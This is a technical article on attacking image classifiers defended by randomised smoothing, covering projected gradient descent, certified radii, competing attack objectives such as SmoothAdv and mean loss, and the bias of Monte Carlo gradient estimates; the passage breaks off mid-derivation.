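# Estimating gradients to attack classifiers defended by randomised smoothing

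## Smoothed classifiers, gradient attacks and why the gradient must be sampled

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier harder to fool. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs a neural network on each copy, and answers with the class predicted most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change under any alteration of the input smaller than a certain radius, and gave a formula for the radius. The answer may also survive larger alterations, and testers attack the classifier to find out how much larger. Most strong attacks follow a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the classifier's error fastest. For a smoothed neural network nobody can compute that gradient exactly, so the tester has to estimate it from random samples, and a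 poor estimate can make the attack fail for reasons unrelated to the defence.

### Adversarial perturbations and projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier get the input wrong. On a photograph, it can be too faint for a person to notice. The tester defines "small" by allowing only images inside a ball of size ε around the original image x. The ℓ2 ball contains every image whose Euclidean distance from x (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values) is at most ε. The ℓ∞ ball contains every image in which no pixel value has changed by more than ε.

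These limits permit different attacks. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image to change by 8 steps at once, giving an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Gaussian smoothing provides an ℓ2 guarantee, so an ℓ2 attack is the natural way to test it.

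Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search such a ball. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the right class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. Starting from x, or from a random point near it, the attack repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here x_t is the image after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, for each pixel. The projection Π moves any image that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball, it clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. For an ℓ2 ball, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give this form of the update for ℓ∞ attacks in *Towards Deep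 Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The sign is optional, and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) step along the raw gradient in their basic version in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*.

To test how well PGD finds the worst image in the ball, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they warned that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case. Unlike an attack on a smoothed classifier, their runs could follow the exact gradient ∇L, because backpropagation (the chain rule applied from output to input) computes it for an ordinary network.

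### The base classifier and its two smoothed versions

Smoothing starts from an ordinary neural network, the base classifier. Write F(x) for its vector of class probabilities and f(x) for its top class. Write δ for Gaussian noise, an independent normal draw for every pixel value with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, then distinguish a soft and a hard way of combining the noisy copies:

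G(x) = E[ F(x + δ) ]

g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + δ) = c ) is largest

The smoothed soft classifier G averages the network's probabilities over noisy copies of the input, while the smoothed hard classifier g counts one vote per copy, regardless of how confident the network is. The two can therefore disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the right class a probability of 0.51 on two thirds of the noisy copies and 0.10 on the rest. The right class wins the vote by two to one, but its average probability is only 0.37, so G gives the wrong class the higher probability.

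Defenders normally deploy and certify g, but attackers normally differentiate G because a vote is a step function. It changes only when the input crosses a boundary, so backpropagation through it returns zero almost everywhere. Salman and colleagues therefore call the direct search for adversarial examples of g "somewhat ill-behaved" and attack G instead. They found empirically that the resulting adversarial examples carry over to g for the networks they trained, but the example above shows why this cannot be guaranteed in general.

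### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that f returns the leading class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the same probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every input within ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

of x. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Take two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. Then p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

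The formula follows from a worst-case argument, which is short for two classes. When an attacker shifts x by a perturbation r, the noisy copies shift with it. Of all the base classifiers that give the leading class 90% of the votes at x, the one that loses the most votes to this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to r. Its vote share for that class falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖r‖/σ), which is 0.61 when the shift has length 0.5 and one half when it has length 0.64. The radius R is therefore the largest that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, as Cohen and colleagues also prove. A real network will seldom have the worst-case boundary, so a perturbation longer than R may or may not change g's prediction.

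Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network either. Cohen and colleagues instead run the network on 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius is wrong.

### An integral over thousands of dimensions

Written out in full, the average that defines G is

G(x) = ∫ F(x + δ) · (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖δ‖²/2σ²) dδ

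where d is the number of pixel values: 3,072 for the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Numerical integration on a grid is hopeless at this size, since even ten grid points per dimension would call for 10^3072 evaluations of the network. An exact answer would need a formula for the integral.

For one simple model there is such a formula. Let the probability of the first of two classes be F(x) = Φ(a·x + b), with a vector of weights a and a constant b. Noise enters only through a·δ, a single normal variable with variance σ²‖a‖², so the thousands of dimensions collapse into one. Now read Φ(a·x + b + a·δ) as the chance that a fresh standard normal draw Z falls below a·x + b + a·δ. Averaging over δ gives the chance that Z − a·δ falls below a·x + b. Since Z − a·δ is itself normal, with variance 1 + σ²‖a‖²,

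G(x) = Φ( (a·x + b) / √(1 + σ²‖a‖²) )

With a·x + b = 2, ‖a‖ = 4 and σ = 0.5, the unsmoothed probability is Φ(2) = 0.977 and the smoothed one is Φ(2/√5) = 0.814. In the hard vote, the first class gets a share of Φ(2/(0.5 × 4)) = Φ(1) = 0.841. The certified radius is then σ × 1 = 0.5, exactly the distance from x to the boundary. The gradient of G follows by ordinary calculus, so a tester can run any gradient estimator on this model and compare the output with the true value.

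The trick does not survive contact with a neural network. After the first non-linear layer the noise is no longer Gaussian, and dozens more layers follow. The gradient fares no better than G itself. Under mild smoothness conditions the slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so

∇G(x)_y = E[ ∇F(x + δ)_y ]

and backpropagation can supply ∇F at any one noisy copy, but the expectation is another integral over all d dimensions. Salman and colleagues, who need the gradient of −log G(x)_y, describe it as "a complicated high dimensional integral" and turn to sampling. Nothing has displaced sampling since, and *RRISE* (2026) still describes it as the standard way to estimate the smoothed top-class probability.

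### Monte Carlo estimates, bias and variance

A Monte Carlo estimate replaces an expectation with an average over random draws. For example, running the network on 100 noisy copies of x and averaging the 100 probabilities gives a Monte Carlo estimate of G(x). The estimate varies somewhat from run to run, and it can be wrong in two ways.

Variance measures how widely an estimator scatters around its own average, and bias is the gap between that average and the true value. If a single noisy copy gives a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, one draw has a variance of 0.16, and the mean of 100 independent draws has a variance of 0.0016. One draw is an unbiased estimate of the mean probability, 0.5, but its negative logarithm is a biased estimate of the loss. It averages 1.20, while the true loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69, so the bias is 0.51.

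The definitions of bias and variance also apply to a gradient estimate, which is a vector. Variance scatters the attack's steps, but some of the scatter cancels over a long run if the tester draws fresh noise each time. Bias pushes the steps in a systematic direction, so taking more of them does not average it away. Even so, Salman and colleagues got their strongest attacks from an estimator that they knew to be biased.

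Drawing more samples reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, but it is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to run 100,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet photograph through their network. An attack of 100 steps with that many copies at each step would take about three hours per photograph, not counting the time for backpropagation.

### Averaging gradients over a defence's randomness

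Attacking through an average came from work on physical objects. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, expectation over transformation (EOT), for making adversarial images that still work when the camera angle or lighting changes. EOT maximises the average log-probability of a chosen wrong class over random rotations, lighting changes, noise and other transformations, drawing new ones as the attack proceeds. Athalye and colleagues printed a toy turtle with a texture designed this way, and a standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

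In 2018 EOT became a tool for attacking defences. Several groups had proposed classifiers that randomise their input or internal workings, and had reported that gradient attacks mostly failed on them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the failures to attacks that computed the gradient for a single random draw. They instead estimated the gradient of the expected output, using the same exchange of gradient and average as above. One of the defences resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers' strongest attack had left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier erred ten times out of ten. Against another defence, which randomly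 switched off neurons, averaging ten gradients per step was enough.

These defences answer each query with one random draw, or a few, whereas a smoothed classifier is in theory a deterministic function that averages over the noise. Its outputs are random in practice only because nobody can compute that average exactly and must estimate it by sampling. An attacker has to change the average itself, and must choose whether to average the loss over the noise, as EOT does, or to average the probabilities first and then take the loss.

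### What an attack can show

A successful attack on a smoothed classifier proves that the ball contains an adversarial image, but when an attack fails, the ball may still contain one that the attack missed. This is why Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the accuracy left after an attack as an upper bound on true robustness, and a proof as a lower bound. They also insist that the attacker should know everything about the defence except the random draws, so someone attacking a smoothed classifier should know the network's weights and σ.

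The bounds on robust accuracy can be far apart. For radius 0.5 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certify 49% of test images with a classifier that is 67% accurate when nobody attacks it. If we ignore the small error from sampling, the true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. A good attack brings the measured accuracy down from 67% towards the true value, but an attack with a useless gradient estimate leaves it near 67% and so could overstate the classifier's robustness by up to 18 points.

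Such overestimates of robustness were common in the years before smoothing. Uesato and colleagues use "obscurity" to mean the gap between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss that a particular attack reaches. They re-tested a denoising defence with a stronger attack, and its score fell from 75% in the original evaluation to 0%. They also attacked the random resizing defence without backpropagated gradients and cut its accuracy from 36% to under 1%.

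Errors in the gradient estimate can only make the measured robustness too high, as long as the final vote uses enough samples. The tester judges the finished image by running the smoothed classifier on it with a fresh set of noisy votes and an option to abstain when no class is clearly ahead. This check does not depend on how the attack produced the image, so a bad gradient estimate cannot make a failed attack count as a success.

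## Choosing the quantity the attack maximises

PGD maximises whatever function the tester gives it. A vote gives it no gradient to follow, so the tester must substitute a smoother quantity and decide where in the calculation to average over the noise. The network first turns a noisy copy of the image into raw scores, called logits. The softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the loss then takes the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The tester can average after any of these stages, or count votes, and the choice can lead to quite different images.

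### Four objectives and the decision rules they match

Write x′ for the attacked image, y for the right class and z_c for the logit of class c. The four candidates, each larger when the attack is doing better, are:

- Loss of the mean probability: −log E[ F(x′ + δ)_y ], which equals −log G(x′)_y
- Mean loss: E[ −log F(x′ + δ)_y ]
- Mean-logit margin, for a wrong class c: E[ z_c(x′ + δ) ] − E[ z_y(x′ + δ) ]
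- Hard-vote probability: P( f(x′ + δ) ≠ y )

The loss of the mean probability matches the smoothed soft classifier G, which averages probabilities and picks the largest. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes a defence that uses the same rule with random image transformations instead of Gaussian noise. In the paper's tests, averaging softmax outputs did better than majority voting.

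The mean-logit margin matches a defence that averages logits and picks the class with the highest average. *Stochastic Security* (2020) defines such a defence, which passes the image through a random clean-up process many times and outputs the expected logits.

Mean loss most closely matches a rule that averages log-probabilities, which *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) adopted for a classifier with a random refinement step. That rule always picks the same class as averaging logits, because a log-probability is a logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every class, and the term cancels when two classes are compared. Mean loss uses only the correct class's log-probability, so it keeps the normalising term and does not exactly match even this rule.

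The smoothed hard classifier g is based on the hard-vote probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats g as a special case of soft smoothing that replaces the softmax with a "hardmax", which gives 1 to the highest score and 0 to the others.

With more than two classes, even the matching objective can be higher for an image that G classifies correctly than for one it misclassifies. Suppose one image has average probabilities of 0.40 for the right class and 0.30 for each of two wrong ones, while another has 0.45 for the right class, 0.50 for one wrong class and 0.05 for the other. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but G misclassifies only the second. The same can happen with votes, because Cohen and colleagues' condition for a misclassification is that some wrong class gets at least as many votes as the right one. A tester can avoid the problem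 by choosing a wrong class and maximising its lead over the right class, though this means repeating the attack for several wrong classes.

### What changes when the logarithm comes first

The function −log p is convex: its graph bends upwards, so a straight line between two points on it lies above the curve. Jensen's inequality turns this into a statement about averages:

E[ −log F(x′ + δ)_y ] ≥ −log E[ F(x′ + δ)_y ]

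The mean loss is therefore never below the loss of the mean probability. The two are equal only when the network gives the right class the same probability on every noisy copy. When that probability varies slightly between copies, the mean loss is higher by roughly the variance of the probability divided by twice the square of its mean.

The mean loss is the loss of the mean probability plus a gap that varies from image to image, so the two objectives can have different maximisers. An attack can raise the mean loss by making the network's output vary more under the noise, which widens the gap without bringing the smoothed classifier any closer to a mistake.

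In a two-class example, perturbation A gives the right class a probability of 0.45 on every noise draw. Perturbation B gives it 0.001 on 30% of draws and 0.9 on the other 70%.

| Quantity | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of the right class | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Loss of the mean probability | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Mean loss | 0.80 | 2.15 |
| Mean-logit margin (wrong minus right) | 0.20 | 0.53 |
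| Share of votes for the wrong class | 100% | 30% |

A fools both smoothed classifiers and B fools neither, but an attack that maximises mean loss would choose B by a wide margin, because each draw that gives the right class a probability of 0.001 contributes a loss of 6.9. These draws raise B's mean loss to 2.15, whereas the loss of its mean probability is only 0.46, and the difference is the Jensen gap. An attack that minimises the right class's mean logit would also choose B, since that logit, measured against the wrong class, is about −0.53 under B and −0.20 under A. B would be the correct choice against a defence that averages logits, which it fools by a larger margin than A does.

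This follows from the gradients. Let p be the right class's probability on one noisy copy and u its logit minus the wrong class's logit, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). A small reduction in u raises that copy's loss at the rate 1 − p and lowers its probability at the rate p(1 − p). Under B, an attack on the mean loss gives a weight of 0.999 to each copy that already fools the network and 0.1 to each copy that does not, a ratio of about ten to one. An attack on the mean probability gives these copies weights of 0.001 and 0.09, so the copies that do not yet fool the network get about ninety times as much weight as those that do. The mean-logit margin weights all copies equally, whatever their u.

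The logarithm has the opposite effect when the attack targets a chosen wrong class t. EOT, as used for the toy turtle, maximises E[log F(x′ + δ)_t]. In the two-class example this is −0.60 for A and −1.61 for B, so the attack would now choose A. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at most log G(x′)_t, so once it passes log 0.5, or −0.69, the target class must have more than half of the average probability. Maximising the untargeted mean loss gives no such guarantee, because it is an upper bound on the loss of the average prediction.

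The targeted version has the opposite fault of being too strict. An image that gives the target class 0.999 on 60% of draws and 0.001 on the rest fools both G and g, but its average log-probability is −2.76, worse than B's. That strictness suits a printed turtle, because each photograph is classified separately and the attacker wants all of them misclassified, but fooling a smoothed classifier takes only a majority of the draws.

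When Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to randomised defences, they wrote the objective as the expectation of f(t(x)), the classifier's output under a random transformation t. That output could be a logit or a probability, so readers can't tell which one an attack averaged just from the fact that it used EOT.

### The mean-loss attack of Cohen and colleagues

The first paper to prove the tight certified radius also contained an attack that maximises mean loss. To test how far robustness extended beyond their guarantee, Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25. For each photograph that it classified correctly and certified at radius R, they searched for an adversarial image within 1.5R and within 2R. The search succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5R and 53% at 2R.

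The attack used the objective from earlier work by Li and colleagues. At each step, it drew 1,000 noise samples, averaged the cross-entropy gradient over them, scaled the result to unit length and moved the photograph 0.1 in that direction. It ran for 20 steps, or 20,000 forward and backward passes per photograph and radius, so too few noise samples probably didn't cause the failures.

Cohen and colleagues named a likelier one, writing that mean loss is "not actually the attack objective of interest" because a misclassification depends on the vote. They left effective attacks on smoothed classifiers outside the scope of their paper.

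The attack may also have taken too few steps. With 100,000 noisy copies and the 1% failure probability used in this test, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 0.98 at σ = 0.25, so 2R is at most about 1.96. Twenty steps of 0.1 cover at most 2.0, so for the most robust photographs the attack could reach the edge of the ball only by moving in an almost straight line.

The success rates are therefore lower bounds on the proportion of photographs that have an adversarial image at those distances. The certificate is not hugely pessimistic, since the attack succeeded on more than half of the photographs at twice the certified radius. Its failure on 83% of them at 1.5R is much harder to interpret, because the classifier may be robust there or the attack may have concentrated on noise draws that were already misclassified.

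### The SmoothAdv objective

Salman and colleagues proposed the loss of the mean probability as the replacement, under the name SmoothAdv:

maximise −log E[ F(x′ + δ)_y ] over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

"Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers" compares SmoothAdv with the problem of maximising mean loss, whose solution it labels "wrong". It argues that the two attacks have different targets. Maximising mean loss looks for an adversarial example of the base classifier that keeps working under Gaussian noise, while SmoothAdv looks for an input at which the smoothed soft classifier gives the right class a low probability. SmoothAdv is the right problem because the classifier under test is the smoothed one.

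The conclusion holds for G, though the description of mean loss is slightly too favourable. Perturbation B has a very high mean loss but fails to fool the network on 70% of the noise draws, so it is hardly an adversarial example that withstands noise. The logarithmic loss increases without limit as the network's error on a draw gets worse, so a few draws that the network gets badly wrong can outweigh many that it classifies correctly.

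Salman and colleagues cited the weak results of Cohen and colleagues' earlier mean-loss attack as evidence that the difference matters in practice. This is suggestive, but Cohen and colleagues tested only one objective, on ImageNet, while Salman and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers. We can't tell from those two experiments alone how much of the improvement came from moving the logarithm.

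The logarithm itself is optional once the average is inside it. It does not change which image is best, so Salman and colleagues note that minimising G(x′)_y is the same problem. The exact gradients also have the same direction:

∇( −log G(x′)_y ) = −∇G(x′)_y / G(x′)_y

An attack that scales every gradient to unit length would take identical steps with or without the logarithm if it could compute the gradients exactly. When it estimates them from samples, the logarithm matters because it introduces a bias. In the extreme case of one noise sample per step, the mean is just that sample's value, so the estimated SmoothAdv gradient is exactly the one a mean-loss attack would use.

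### From the soft average to the hard vote

Salman and colleagues offer a second derivation, in an appendix, that starts from the hard classifier g and arrives at the same objective. The vote share of the right class is an average of ones and zeros, one for each noisy copy on which y has the highest logit and zero for the others. They replace this step function with a softmax that has an adjustable sharpness β, also called the inverse temperature:

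E[ e^{β z_y(x′ + δ)} / Σ_c e^{β z_c(x′ + δ)} ]

As β grows, the softmax approaches the one-or-zero step and the average approaches the vote share. At β = 1 the softmax is the network's ordinary one, so the average is G(x′)_y, the quantity SmoothAdv minimises. SmoothAdv is therefore an approximate attack on the hard vote, with the sharpness determined by the network's training.

How good the approximation is depends on the network. The network in the earlier example gives the right class 0.51 on two thirds of the noisy copies of an image and 0.10 on the rest. The average is only 0.37, so SmoothAdv would count that image as a success, although g still classifies it correctly. Raising β to 10 lifts the average only to 0.40. The average reaches one half at a β of about 27 and 0.59 at β = 50, which is still below the true vote share of 0.67.

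A sharpness of β = 50 would make the gradient too small to use for most images, because it nearly vanishes unless some noisy copy lies close to the boundary. Each copy's weight is now βq(1 − q), where q is the sharpened probability. A copy with probability 0.51 would still have a weight of about 5, but at 0.6 the weight drops to less than one ten-millionth, and at 0.9 it is effectively zero. Salman and colleagues say that a larger β should improve the quality of the best solution but make it harder to find. A tester could start at β = 1 and increase it gradually once the vote is close, but they left open whether tuning β gives a stronger attack.

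Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, raise a related objection from the defender's side. Earlier training methods replaced the vote share with the mean probability, which steers the network towards probabilities near 1. The certified radius does not require such high probabilities, because a network that picks the right class on every noisy copy with modest confidence still gets all the votes. Jeong and Shin trained networks to give consistent outputs under noise and found that their confidences were lower and steadier than those of networks trained with other methods.

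The objection concerns training, but it also matters for testing. When a network is nearly certain on every copy, its probabilities nearly match its votes, so attacking G is close to attacking g. Lower confidence leaves more room for G and g to disagree, although they won't if the confidence hardly varies between copies. The problem arises when the network is hesitant on copies it classifies correctly and certain on copies it gets wrong. A tester can check for this by comparing the outputs of G and g on the attacked images. If a large share of the images fool G but not g, that suggests the objective is the weak part of the attack.

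### Maximising a target logit

Logits have a practical attraction. When the network is almost certain of the right class, 1 − p is close to zero and the gradients of both cross-entropy objectives shrink with it, whereas a logit has no ceiling and its gradient need not fade. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, maximised the mean logit of a target class,

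E[ z_t(x′ + δ) ]

using N = 20 noise samples per step. Their purpose was to see what the resulting images looked like. Researchers had already found that pushing an adversarially trained network towards a class draws recognisable features of that class into the picture, and Kaur and colleagues showed that smoothed networks do the same.

They chose the logit over the cross-entropy of the mean probability because, when they compared the two in an appendix, they judged that the logit produced images that looked more like the target class. They also noted that the average logit gradient is unbiased, and that they knew of no unbiased estimator for the cross-entropy version.

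This finding is about image quality and does not show which loss changes more predictions, especially when the perturbation budget is small. Kaur and colleagues gave no success rates for the two losses. They allowed perturbations of ℓ2 length 40, which is eighty times the radius of 0.5 common in ImageNet robustness tests and large enough to change much of the photograph. The step sizes also differed, at 2.0 for cross-entropy and 0.7 for the logit.

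An attack that maximises the target's logit can also succeed by raising every logit by the same amount, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The mean-logit margin avoids this by subtracting the right class's logit. A few extreme draws can still dominate the average, as they do in perturbation B, and some training methods make such draws more likely. Jeong and Shin observed that networks trained with MACER, which maximises a soft version of the certified radius, produced logits that varied over a much wider range under noise.

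### Evidence from other randomised defences

Defences other than Gaussian smoothing offer some evidence of what happens when the attack's objective and the classifier's decision rule disagree. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examines classifiers that answer each query with one network picked at random from a set. In its two-network example, each network is fooled by a different perturbation, and either perturbation would fool the ensemble half of the time. An adapted version of PGD instead targets an auxiliary classifier that need not belong to the ensemble, and ends at a perturbation that fools neither network, so the measured robustness is too high.

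In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested purification defences, which pass an image through a random generative process to remove any perturbation before classifying it. They defined the defended classifier by its expected logits, and their attack applies the loss to logits averaged over 20 purification runs, so its objective matches the decision rule. They compared this attack with DiffAttack, an earlier method that adds a surrogate loss based on reconstruction error.

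Du and colleagues evaluated the finished CIFAR-10 images in two ways, with one purification run per image and with an average over 50. Against a continuous diffusion defence, averaging lowered accuracy under their own attack from 45.7% to 42.7% but raised it under DiffAttack from 55.5% to 61.6%. Against a discrete diffusion defence, accuracy fell from 40.2% to 35.3% under their attack and rose from 64.7% to 67.7% under DiffAttack. One would expect this pattern if DiffAttack's images often relied on unlucky draws.

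However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because Du and colleagues also fixed problems they had found in existing implementations of the gradient calculation, which may account for part of the difference. A result for averaged logits also does not transfer directly to Gaussian smoothing, where the defender normally counts votes. For a vote, perturbation B is still a reason not to use the mean-logit margin, and the mean probability is the better starting point.

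## Backpropagating through noisy copies: which losses give unbiased gradients

The attack needs the gradient of the tester's chosen objective at every step. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw m noise samples, backpropagate through the network at each noisy copy of the image and average the results. For several objectives this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average, even with a single sample. It is biased for the loss of the mean probability, the objective that Salman and colleagues recommend, because that loss takes the logarithm after averaging. The bias is small when m is large but can be larger than the gradient itself when m is 1 or 2.

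### Moving the gradient inside the average

Take any objective that is the mean of some function h of the noisy copy:

J(x′) = E[ h(x′ + δ) ]

Here h might be the right class's probability, a logit or the cross-entropy. The noise has the same distribution whatever the image, so x′ affects J only by moving the points at which the network evaluates h. If pixel j changes by a small amount t, every noisy copy changes by t in that pixel and nowhere else. With e_j for the unit vector along pixel j,

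[ J(x′ + t e_j) − J(x′) ] / t = E[ ( h(x′ + δ + t e_j) − h(x′ + δ) ) / t ]

This holds exactly for every t. As t shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the slope of J, and the quotient inside the expectation becomes the slope that backpropagation computes at one noisy copy. If the limit can pass through the expectation, then ∇J(x′) = E[ ∇h(x′ + δ) ], and the tester can estimate it with

ĝ = (1/m) Σ ∇h(x′ + δ_i)

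This is the pathwise estimator. It is unbiased for every m, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values.

Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, survey this estimator alongside two other families. They prefer unbiased estimators because convergence guarantees for stochastic optimisation depend on them, but say biased ones can be useful if handled with more care. These guarantees are modest for an attack, because the loss surface has many peaks and unbiased gradients may still lead to a poor peak.

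### When the exchange holds

The gradient estimate is unbiased if h is differentiable at x′ + δ for almost every noise draw δ and the difference quotients inside the expectation stay below a bound with a finite mean under the noise. The dominated convergence theorem then lets the limit move inside the expectation. *Unbiased estimates for gradients of stochastic network performance measures* (2012) uses this argument for systems of queues and gives conditions under which taking a maximum or minimum preserves unbiasedness.

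The most common building block of image classifiers, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs max(0, u), which has a kink at u = 0 where the slope is undefined. For a fixed network, these kinks lie on thin surfaces in the space of images, and an image with Gaussian noise added has probability zero of landing exactly on one. A network of ReLUs, convolutions and fixed scaling layers also has a maximum slope, which provides the required bound. Adding the softmax and cross-entropy keeps the slope bounded, because the gradient of −log F(x)_y with respect to the logits never has a length above √2, however small F(x)_y becomes.

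The hard vote fails the second condition. Suppose an image has one pixel, x, and the base classifier outputs "wrong class" whenever x + δ is above zero. With σ = 0.5, the wrong class's vote share is Φ(x/0.5), which rises at a rate of 0.80 at x = 0. Backpropagation returns a slope of zero on every draw, so the average is also zero. This estimate has zero variance, so checking the variance alone would not reveal the error. The jump makes the difference quotient as large as 1/t on the few draws that cross the boundary, and the whole gradient comes from those draws. Estimating the gradient from samples requires a method that uses only the classifier's outputs.

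An unbiased estimate of a value can therefore have a useless gradient. In *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that the fraction of votes in a sample is an unbiased estimate of the true vote share, but they replace it with the average probability for training, partly because vote fractions from a few samples are too coarse when there are many classes.

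### Losses that need no correction

The argument covers four of the objectives a tester is likely to use. In each case the attack averages the gradient of one quantity over the noisy copies:

- For the mean probability, it averages ∇F(x′ + δ_i)_y and steps in the opposite direction.
- For a mean logit, it averages ∇z_t(x′ + δ_i).
- For the mean loss, it averages −∇log F(x′ + δ_i)_y.
- For a margin against a fixed wrong class c, it averages ∇z_c(x′ + δ_i) − ∇z_y(x′ + δ_i).

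Kaur and colleagues give a two-line proof that the gradient estimate for the mean logit is unbiased. The mean-loss attack of Cohen and colleagues also had an unbiased gradient estimate, but for the wrong objective.

None of these losses applies a non-linear operation after the averaging. *Efficient Debiased Evidence Estimation by Multilevel Monte Carlo Sampling* (2020) gives the general rule for an average inside another average. If the only operation between them is affine (multiplying by constants and adding constants), the two merge into a single average, and ordinary sampling gives an unbiased estimate. Otherwise, the straightforward estimate is biased. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, apply the same distinction to attacks. Averaging the outputs before computing the loss gives the same gradient as averaging the gradients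 of the separate losses if the loss is a margin against a fixed class, but not if it is cross-entropy.

### A margin against whichever wrong class leads

Testers often choose the target class from the current batch of noise. They average the logits over the batch, find the wrong class with the highest average and increase its lead over the right class. This loss is not linear, because it contains a maximum over the wrong classes. Its gradient estimates are unbiased only while the same wrong class has the highest average in every batch that the attack might draw. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* uses this loss and describes its gradient estimates as unbiased because the loss is linear, which is accurate only under that condition.

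Suppose there are two wrong classes, a and b, and two equally likely noise draws. On the first draw the logits of a and b are 3 and 0, and on the second they are 0 and 2. The true means are 1.5 and 1.0, so the attack should push towards a. With one sample per step, it pushes towards b half the time. With two, it pushes towards b when both samples are the second draw, which happens a quarter of the time. The larger of the two sample means also overestimates the true maximum of 1.5, averaging 2.5 with one sample and 2.0 with two.

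When one wrong class has a clear lead, the chance of picking another falls exponentially as the number of noisy copies, m, grows, so the bias soon becomes negligible. Near a tie, the bias can be as large as the difference between the two classes' gradients, and it persists until m is large enough to show reliably which class leads. This probably does little harm to most attacks, since they succeed if the image is classified as either class. It could matter if the two gradients conflict and the attack keeps switching between them. Choosing the class at the start and keeping it removes the problem, but requires a separate run for each class the tester wants to try.

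### The plug-in estimator

Write p_i for F(x′ + δ_i)_y, the right class's probability on the i-th noisy copy, and G for its true mean, G(x′)_y. The gradient that SmoothAdv needs is −∇G/G. Salman and colleagues estimate it by replacing the true mean with the sample mean Ĝ = (1/m) Σ p_i and backpropagating through −log Ĝ:

ĝ = −∇Ĝ / Ĝ = −( Σ ∇p_i ) / ( Σ p_i )

They state that this converges to the true gradient as m grows but is biased for any fixed m. It remains the usual choice, and *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) restates it unchanged. The safest way to compute it is to combine the network's log-probabilities with log-sum-exp, which avoids dividing by a sum that has rounded to zero.

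Since ∇p_i = p_i ∇log p_i, the estimate is also a weighted average of the gradients that a mean-loss attack would use:

ĝ = Σ w_i ( −∇log p_i ), with w_i = p_i / Σ p_j

A mean-loss attack gives every copy a weight of 1/m. The plug-in estimator gives more weight to copies on which the right class still has a high probability p, and less to copies that already fool the network. This correction makes SmoothAdv the better objective, but it operates only within a batch. A copy with p = 0.001 gets almost no weight if another copy in the batch has p = 0.9, but it gets a weight of 1/m if all the copies have p = 0.001.

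When m = 1, the weight is always 1, so the estimate matches a mean-loss gradient. Salman and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifiers with m = 1.

### Where the bias comes from

The numerator and the denominator of −∇Ĝ/Ĝ are each unbiased, but the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. To see how large the discrepancy is, write the sample mean as Ĝ = G(1 + e), where e is the relative sampling error. It has mean zero and variance Var(p)/(mG²). When e is small,

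1/Ĝ ≈ (1 − e + e²) / G

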